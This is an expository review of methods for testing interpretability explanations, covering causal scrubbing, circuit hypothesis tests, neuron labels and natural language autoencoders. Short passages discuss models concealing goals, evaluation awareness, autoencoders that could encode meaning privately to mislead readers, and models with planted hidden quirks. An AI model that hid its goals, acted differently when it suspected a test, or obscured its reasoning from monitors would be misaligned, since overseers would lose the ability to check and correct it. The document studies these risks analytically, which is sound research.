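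In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Their example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is readable from that layer, but an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a claim about this intervention on the tested prompts. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new ways of getting around refusals. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered.

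A researcher can test what a specified change to a specified activation would do by running the same prompt with and without the change. For such cases, Joshi and colleagues' view that claims on the top rung are largely unverifiable seems too pessimistic. It is much harder to find out what the model would have done if it had "recognized the request as harmful", because that requires knowing which activations encode the recognition.

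### Three tests on one network

An ablation overwrites an internal value with one that carries no information about the current input. Researchers test whether the named parts are sufficient by overwriting everything else and checking whether the output stays the same. They test whether the named parts are necessary by overwriting them and checking whether the behavior disappears. In the digit network, the rival explanation implies that A doesn't matter, but replacing A's value with its value on a randomly chosen input leaves the output the same only 80.8 percent of the time.

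Ablation tests a list of parts, not what the parts represent. Someone who wrongly thought that A signals a first digit above 4 would still have the right list. Causal scrubbing also tests the meanings, by making every replacement that the explanation implies is harmless:

1. Pick an input, such as 5, 1, 5, and record the network's output.
2. For each node that the explanation names, borrow its value from another input on which it should mean the same thing. If A signals a first digit above 3, its value can come from 8, 6, 8. B's value can come from any input whose second digit is 3 or less.
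3. For the nodes that the explanation leaves out, borrow values from a random input.
4. Compute the output from the borrowed values, compare it with the recorded one, and repeat with new inputs.

In a deeper network, the researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds each borrowed node, back to the input. One run can then combine pieces of dozens of inputs. If the threshold is wrongly set at 4, the procedure lets A's value on a 4 replace its value on a 2, and the output changes in 6.4 percent of runs.

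An interchange intervention makes swaps that *should* change the output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind it, in which the explanation is a small program with its own variables. For example, a researcher runs the network on a base input of 2, 1, 2, which gives 0, and on a source input of 7, 5, 7. The researcher then copies A's value from the source run into the base run and sets the program's variable "first digit above 3" to true. The program and the network now both output 1. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two outputs match.

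The table gives the percentage of cases in which the output matches each explanation's prediction. The ablation replaces the values of nodes outside the explanation with values from random inputs, and the interchange intervention swaps the value of the node that supposedly carries the first variable.

| Explanation | Ordinary data | Ablation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
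| Output depends on A and B (true) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output depends on C and B | 100 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| As the first, but A signals a digit above 4 | 96 | 100 | 93.6 | 96 |

The explanation models here are exact, so one mismatch refutes them. A real explanation leaves some of the network's behavior unexplained, so its explanation model has to include an expected rate of mismatches. None of the three scores provides that rate.

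In language models, a variable often corresponds to a direction in the activation vector rather than to one node. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

h_new = W⁻¹ [ (I − D) W h_base + D W h_source ]

W is an invertible matrix that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that picks the coordinates to copy. Researchers usually train W to make the swaps succeed, so they should measure accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs.

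### Reading the scores

The rival explanation relies on a node with no effect, but its accuracy is still 80.8 percent because most swaps shouldn't change the output. In the 19.2 percent of pairs where it predicts a change, the network never follows the prediction, so researchers should report the accuracy on those pairs separately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly argues that one overall accuracy hides how failures are spread over the inputs, and it looks for subsets of inputs on which the explanation always holds. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the accuracy uses only the program's output under the intervention, not its variables or causal graph, so two programs with the same outputs on the tested swaps get the same score.

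The score also depends on which swaps the researcher tries. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines it as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If a program has many variables, swapping each with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5. After 1,000 independent trials, the paper's simplest 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side of the measured average. Narrowing that to one point takes about 18,400 trials, although a method that adapts to the observed variance reduced the number needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. Asiaee also gives intervals that stay valid if the researcher watches the results come in and stops early, and weights that allow extra trials where failures seem likely without changing the average being estimated.

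Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The explanation being tested involves three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. According to the explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Scores were scaled so that 100 percent is the original performance and 0 percent is the performance with randomly shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the explanation scored 88 and 84 percent. The full version, which makes more specific claims and so allows more replacements, scored 72 percent.

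The group also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The standard account recovered only 35 percent of performance, but adding several pathways raised this to 86 percent.

A high score can still be misleading. If two properties always coincide in the data, swapping between matching inputs can't distinguish them, so the claim that A signals a *third* digit above 3 would also pass. Redwood Research also notes that drawing related parts from separate inputs can remove harmful variation and make a bad explanation look better. One of the researchers later said they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. Buck Shlegeris, a member of the group, said the negative results led the group to abandon interpretability work a few months later.

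### Hypothesis tests for circuits

These scores don't come with a rule for deciding when a circuit has failed. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, provide such rules, and theirs is the fullest statistical test of circuits. They studied six circuits. Two were hand-coded, meaning that a compiler had turned a known program into a transformer, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers:

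- The induction circuit continues repeated sequences.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect-object circuit completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Let s(M) be the full model's score on an example, s(C) the score of the circuit with everything else ablated, and s(M without C) the score after removing the circuit. Each test has a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the data contradict it:

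- **Equivalence.** The circuit beats the full model on about half of the examples: |P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < 0.1, where 0.1 is the tolerance.
- **Independence.** Across examples, s(M without C) is statistically independent of s(M). If the circuit does all the work, what remains shouldn't do better on the examples where the full model does better.
- **Minimality.** Removing a given edge (a connection between components) changes the circuit's score by more than removing a superfluous edge would, at least 90 percent of the time. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those, 1,000 or 10,000 times depending on the circuit. They also applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

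In all three cases, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-coded circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

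The original table's caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but in the text a tick means a pass. The text must be right, because the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669. Two of the passes are also weaker evidence than they appear. The hand-coded circuits pass the equivalence test by construction, because they score exactly the same as their full models. Neither ever beats the other, so the test can't be applied. The main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from superfluous ones.

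The circuits clearly fail the equivalence test. They outperform the full model on only 3 percent of examples for induction, 7 percent for greater-than, 10 percent for docstring and 24 percent for indirect objects. The test ignores the size of the difference, however, so a circuit that is always worse by a negligible amount fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the examples and far too low on the rest passes.

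An explanation also passes more easily when there is little data, because a weak test rarely rejects anything. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault, and their induction data consist of 40 sequences.

They also ran two more lenient tests against 100 random circuits. These reverse the burden of proof, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if the evidence shows that it matches the full model better than at least 90 percent of random circuits do. At the 0.05 level, it must beat at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 percent as many edges as the full model. The docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30 percent as many edges as the full model.

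In the other lenient test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this held for all except the docstring circuit. So these circuits are much better than chance, but they aren't exact accounts of the behavior. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20 percent of the indirect-object circuit's edges and about 50 percent of the greater-than circuit's with little loss.

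### Circuit tests since then

Later circuits have also easily outperformed random ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied circuits for the distinction between living and non-living things in four language models. When each circuit was just large enough to recover 85 percent of the model's performance, it outperformed random circuits of the same size by 86 to 94 percentage points.

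*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared each task's circuit with the circuits for other tasks, a harder test than comparing it with random components. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and measured the damage from ablation on held-out examples. For most tasks, removing a circuit made of whole attention heads and multilayer perceptrons did more damage than removing random components of the same types. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a different method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. A circuit found for addition, for example, may be necessary for addition only because the model needs it for tasks in general.

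Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied between examples. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit.

Different circuits can also perform equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges, yet they worked on the tokens used to extract the others. A core that most of them shared recovered at least 99 percent of their performance in all but the smallest of five models. Passing an ablation test therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that would pass.

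A circuit can outperform the model it is meant to explain. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) selected attention heads on one set of prompts and tested them on new prompts. On one kind of label, the intact model had a margin of +0.55, 189 selected heads alone had +0.89, and a random set of heads had −0.64. The selected heads are plainly relevant, but the rest of the network must have been lowering the model's margin. An explanation that leaves it out therefore predicts better performance than the model has.

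### The replacement value

All of these results depend on what replaces the ablated values, as in the toy network of Méloux and colleagues. Besides zero and a value from a random input, a common choice is the average. Suppose the digit network outputs 1 whenever A + B is at least 0.5. Setting A to its average, 0.6, makes the output always 1, which changes it on 16 percent of inputs. Setting A to zero changes the output on 24 percent of inputs, and setting A to its value on a random input changes it on 19.2 percent.

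Redwood Research prefers the random input, which removes only the connection to the current input. Using an average removes all variation, which the network may rely on. The average may also be a value that never occurs, as 0.6 is for A.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that, on the indirect-object circuit, replacing values with those from random inputs gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The difference was statistically significant for ablations of whole components but not of single edges. Computing the averages over larger datasets also gave higher scores.

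The choice between keeping whole components and keeping individual edges can matter even more. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges the circuit leaves out. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own edges. A circuit diagram without an ablation rule therefore does not yield a definite prediction, and a researcher who changes the rule after seeing the score has changed the explanation model.

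### Activations the network never produces

Replacing part of an activation can create a combination that no input produces. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose all activations for one class lie within a circle of radius r, with one at the right edge and another at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the right-edge activation with the second coordinate of the top one gives a point 1.41r from the center, outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. They also tested three common techniques on real networks, and each moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

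Some unnatural activations are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the change has no effect downstream. In other cases, the unnatural activation switches on a pathway that is normally inactive. That pathway might produce the output the explanation predicted, which the researcher would take as confirmation. It might also change the behavior in a way the experiment doesn't measure. Which changes are harmful depends on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a training penalty that keeps the swapped activations closer to natural ones.

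Some interventions can't avoid creating combinations that the network never produced on the data. In the digit data, for example, A and C are always equal, so any intervention that distinguishes them does this. It is reasonable to compare intervened and natural activations with a general statistic, such as a classifier's accuracy, and to trust a result more if it holds under several kinds of replacement.

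### Circuits on new inputs

New inputs can sometimes break the same correlation without intervening on the network. The digits 7, 1, 2 make A equal to 1 and C equal to 0. The rival explanation predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1. This kind of test avoids artificial activations, but the researcher has to find inputs on which the explanations disagree.

Circuits often fail when the inputs change. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four standard tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the indirect-object sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, for 136 pairs across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

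In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93 percent of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth. An explanation of the task in general would have predicted success on both sets of questions.

Mixed data can hide this. With a dataset split evenly between addition and box examples, a single circuit recovered 92 percent of performance on addition and 70 percent on boxes. The circuit for each task alone did very badly on the other. A circuit with a good average score may therefore combine two mechanisms, so researchers should test each kind of input separately.

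*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits whose output provably stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples, not just sampled ones. The guarantee holds for a fixed set of replacement values and doesn't extend to inputs outside the region, such as sentences with a new structure.

### Predicting how a network will generalize

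Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internal activity on familiar inputs predicts its behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer on all of the training data:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets.
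- The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens.

The new strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them. Every network classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely on the new ones. Eighteen judged new strings by the first bracket alone, a rule that fails on many familiar strings, so tests on familiar data alone would have given no reason to suspect it.

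Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separate positions where more brackets have closed than opened from other positions. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on new strings. But 32 percent of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

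When Li and colleagues split the networks at random, training settings such as the number of layers were better than the heads at predicting whether a network followed the rule. The settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85, where the score is the probability of ranking a random rule-follower above a random non-follower, and guessing gives 0.5. For networks trained with a combination of settings that the predictor had never seen, the settings' score fell to 0.54 and the heads' to 0.73. The heads therefore provide some information that the training settings don't about whether a network follows the rule.

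A natural explanation is that these heads carry out the nesting rule. To test it, Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens. In networks whose heads attended to the violations on new strings, this ablation weakened the nesting rule, as the explanation predicts. But many networks had heads that attended to either the violations or the other positions, depending on how the string ended. Those networks followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so their heads had been working against the rule even though they had helped to predict it.

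The ablation's effect also depended on the inputs. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Ablating the heads on familiar strings alone would have been a poor guide to what they do on new ones.

In a second setting, ablation left behavior on new inputs essentially unchanged. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Both rules fit the training sentences. Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences were more likely to move that auxiliary in new ones. But ablating those heads in the 59 models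 that had them changed the average probability of the right auxiliary by less than one percentage point.

The successful predictions support the claim that, among networks trained this way, a visible attention pattern is a sign of the rule a network has learned. They don't show that the pattern implements the rule, and for many of the bracket networks the ablations are evidence that it doesn't. The unchanged behavior in the question task is weaker evidence, because other parts of the model may take over the heads' function when they are ablated. Li and colleagues regard a negative ablation result as weak evidence against a mechanism.

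Establishing the link between pattern and rule required many small networks whose behavior on new inputs was easy to classify. A researcher studying one large language model has only a single case. To build comparable evidence, they would have to make many separate predictions about that model, on inputs where rival explanations disagree, and record them before running it.

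## Checking explanations written in English

An explanation such as "active on legal contracts" contains no numbers, so a reader has to decide how active the feature should be on a lease, a privacy policy or a courtroom drama. The reader can be a person, a language model or even an image generator. Two careful readers may disagree about the privacy policy and so derive different predictions from the same explanation. A check on an English explanation therefore always tests the text and the reader together, which makes the reader an auxiliary assumption.

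### Simulated neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both writing explanations and predicting activations from them. One language model received text excerpts marked with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second model, the simulator, received only the explanation and some other text, and estimated the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

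The simulator gives a probability to each number from 0 to 10, so a computer could draw replicates from it. Bills and colleagues used only the average of each distribution, so they got a fidelity score from a simulator that could have served as an explanation model. They also warned, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a label can score well because it names something that merely accompanies the real cause of the activations. Such a label may fail when the data change.

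Jing Huang and colleagues tested the same explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They first read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all inputs that mention the concept and on no others. They then read it as a claim that intervening on the neuron changes how the network handles the concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The first reading is harsh, because people who write "active on contracts" rarely mean "on all contracts and nothing else", but it specifies which inputs would refute the explanation.

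### From a label to new inputs

A newer kind of check generates inputs from the label. SAGE does this with sentences, and Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do it with images in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. They first drop neurons whose strongest activations are not much larger than their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, they group the 20 images that activate it most and match each group to short descriptions. They then use an image generator to make new images from each description and measure how often these activate the neuron strongly. One neuron had a rate of 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards", although both descriptions came from images that had activated it.

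On one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, their descriptions had an average rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best rival method. The comparison probably favors their method, because it removes descriptions that fail on this measure. The rate also doesn't count what a neuron does on pictures that don't match its description. Pictures of a curly dense coat presumably show a dog, so a neuron that responds to any dog would pass with that description.

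### Natural language autoencoders

Labels describe what a neuron or feature does across many inputs. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead describes one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two modified copies of the target network:

- The verbalizer receives the activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs, z.
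- The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and returns a vector ĥ, its estimate of h.

Untrained copies produce nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so the developers first had a Claude model summarize many text snippets, telling it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They then trained the two together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries.

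The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The first stage of training reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. As with a sparse autoencoder, the score measures how much information the code carries, not whether its claims are true.

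The two copies could develop a private code that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs, and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Testing a text by editing it

Because the reconstructor turns any text into a vector, researchers can edit an explanation and derive an intervention from the edit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added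 the difference Δ between the two results to the real activation:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half of the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model.

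Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even one. The developers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at a single token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction, although the edit did not change the words "odd" and "even". This tested a prediction about behavior that could have failed. The result is fragile, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and the developers could not reproduce the experiment on Anthropic's public interface.

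### A true statement that earns no reward

The reconstructor returns a single vector, which limits the texts that training can reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show the problem with four equally likely activations in a plane: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the real activation is (1, 0) and the text is "the activation is horizontal". The text is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

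Let H be the activation, u the reconstructor's guess, and μ the average of all activations compatible with the text. H and u both have length 1, because the autoencoder rescales every activation to that length. The expected squared error is then

E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2u·μ

and the best possible guess brings it down to 2 − 2‖μ‖. Without the text, the four directions average to zero, so the best loss is 2. With the text, two opposite directions remain. They also average to zero, so the best loss is still 2. For instance, the guess (1, 0) has an error of 0 half of the time and 4 the other half. On average, the verbalizer gains nothing by writing the sentence.

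Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text together with a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

x = aH + bε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. In their illustration b/a is 0.6, and x happens to be a · (0.55, 0.5). Without the text, Bayes' rule gives (1, 0) a probability of 51 percent and (0, 1) a probability of 44 percent. The best estimate is a compromise at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text excludes (0, 1), which raises the probability of (1, 0) to 96 percent. The best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error drops to 0.008.

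The verbalizer's reward combines such errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. In the example, the reward is about log 2 higher for the sentence than for an uninformative one. This difference is the information gained by halving a set of equally likely possibilities.

Flow-NLA thus learns a distribution over activations for each text, p(h | z), and can generate replicates from it. Lek and colleagues drew 16 artificial activations per text and compared their spread with that of real ones. Outside the 64 directions of greatest variance, the ratio of artificial to real variance fell from 1.26 to 1.00 during training. This comparison is necessary because reconstructions can improve while the artificial activations become too much alike. This happened in an earlier version with a different reward, where FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50 while the same ratio fell from 0.96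 to 0.78.

### Useful texts with false details

Lek and colleagues also evaluated four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model that saw only the explanations correctly answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. When the same model compared the claims in each explanation with the source text, it found that 76 to 93 percent of the claims it could assess were unsupported or contradicted.

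Both results can be true because the false details are usually close to the truth. For example, one source sentence gives a man's stage name and then his real name. The explanation conveys that somebody's real name is being given, but it gives three different made-up names. A reader could use it to answer a question about the topic, but not about who the man is.

The developers had reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, they found that it rose. They combined the share of bad claims, R, with the number of writing defects per explanation, D, into a confabulation index that compares both with their values at the start of reinforcement learning:

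I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

The correlation between FVE and this index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Much of the increase in the index also probably comes from worse writing. The share of bad claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, while the explanations gained 0.7 to 1 writing defects each, from a starting level below 1.

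The table compares their retrained autoencoders with Flow-NLA. The behavior score measures predictions of whether the target network will answer, refuse or ask for clarification. All scores except the defects are percentages.

| Target network | Training | Questions right | Bad claims | Behavior score | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 1.63 |
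| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 84.2 | 77.8 | 82.4 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 84.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 77.5 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 69.6 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims and is about as useful for answering questions, though it predicts behavior slightly worse on two of the three networks. Most of its claims are still unsupported. Its reward is higher for texts that make the activation predictable, and an invented detail can make it predictable if the theme is right.

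### Identifying an activation or explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that no reconstruction score can test what an explanation claims about an activation's role. In their example, the first part of an explanation names apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and the second part claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second part explains what the activation does, but replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector.

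They find support in the developers' own data. Deleting true claims from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the source text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. A score that tracks closeness to the right activation would produce this ordering, but a score that tracked truth would treat all false claims alike. All the deleted claims described the source text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what an activation does.

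Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee what a human reader will learn. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person who took the words at face value would be misled.

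Denamganaï also measured what readers learn from the explanations, using about 95 conversations for each of two networks. A reader had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of accounts, and scores were scaled so that chance-level evidence gets 0 percent and a perfect ranking gets 100 percent. When the other accounts described different conversations, readers of the Qwen explanations scored 58 to 74 percent. When the others were copies of the true account with one or two claims altered, a language model reading the explanations scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same language model scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. Readers can therefore identify the conversation well from the explanations but learn its details poorly, which agrees with Lek and colleagues' findings.

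Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a hypothesis to confirm by other methods, even when reconstruction from it succeeds. They advise reading the texts for themes instead of individual claims, and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the developers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

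Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where people most need it, because a production model that conceals a goal comes with no record of that goal to check against. The developers' main example is evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They showed that signs of it in the explanations became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic, and that steering the model toward or away from this suspicion had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state changes between tests and ordinary use, but a state that encoded only "this prompt looks artificial" would pass the same checks.

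Šekrst and Geld are right about the reconstruction score. The experiment with rewards and penalties is stronger evidence, because it tested how changing a claim affected behavior. They themselves recommend routinely running this kind of test, in which a researcher edits the part of the text that assigns a role to the activation, steers with the difference, and marks the claim as unverified if the edit doesn't change the reconstruction.

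### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

If an explanation captures why a network behaved as it did, it should help a reader predict what the network would do on a slightly different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a large test of this kind called CHIVE. It has four steps:

1. Run the target network 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
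2. Have a language model look for unexpected behavior in the responses.
3. Have an investigating agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's account of the cause.

In one case, the network Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, whose parameter names implied a different range from the one its arithmetic produced. The error occurred in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

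Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they left out those in between. After filtering for clear causes and clean edits, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma. A language model then estimated the probability of each claim from the transcript alone, or from the transcript and one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The score is the probability that the language model gives a random true claim a higher estimate than a random false one.

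| Reader | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any reader, and two of them clearly harmed Gemini's predictions. The natural language autoencoder harmed predictions by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.14, depending on the reader. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the reader when they trained networks to explain their own behavior in words. Those explanations improved the predictions of weak readers but misled strong ones with specific details that were stated confidently and often wrong.

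To see why the tools failed, the researchers examined the natural language autoencoder's texts for 479 edits that had changed the behavior. The texts named the edited feature as the cause in only three cases (0.6 percent). Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by just 0.001. The texts mostly made Opus more likely to answer that the edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

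The result is limited because anyone with access to the network could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its effect, while the tools are mainly useful for questions that no edit can settle. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, either. The tools have done better in audits of networks that researchers had deliberately given a hidden quirk. The activations in such a network often contain a concept that the prompt doesn't mention, so an odd word in the explanation is a good clue. But the cause of natural behavior is usually somewhere in the prompt, and the reader needs to know which part.

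Karvonen and colleagues also tested the defense that the texts help suggest hypotheses. They described four behaviors from the developers' case studies to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. The cause the developers had found with the autoencoder was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every behavior and model. Four examples can't settle the matter, but they suggest that choosing between plausible causes is harder than thinking of them.

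### More training does not always help

The most recent results are in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026). One test checks whether explanations reveal things that the network Qwen3-8B doesn't report when asked, such as the native language of an essay's author or the period a book comes from. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the document. This doesn't contradict Denamganaï's finding that the conversation is the better source. Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the document alone, so the document contained the information and Qwen, the weaker reader, had trouble extracting it.

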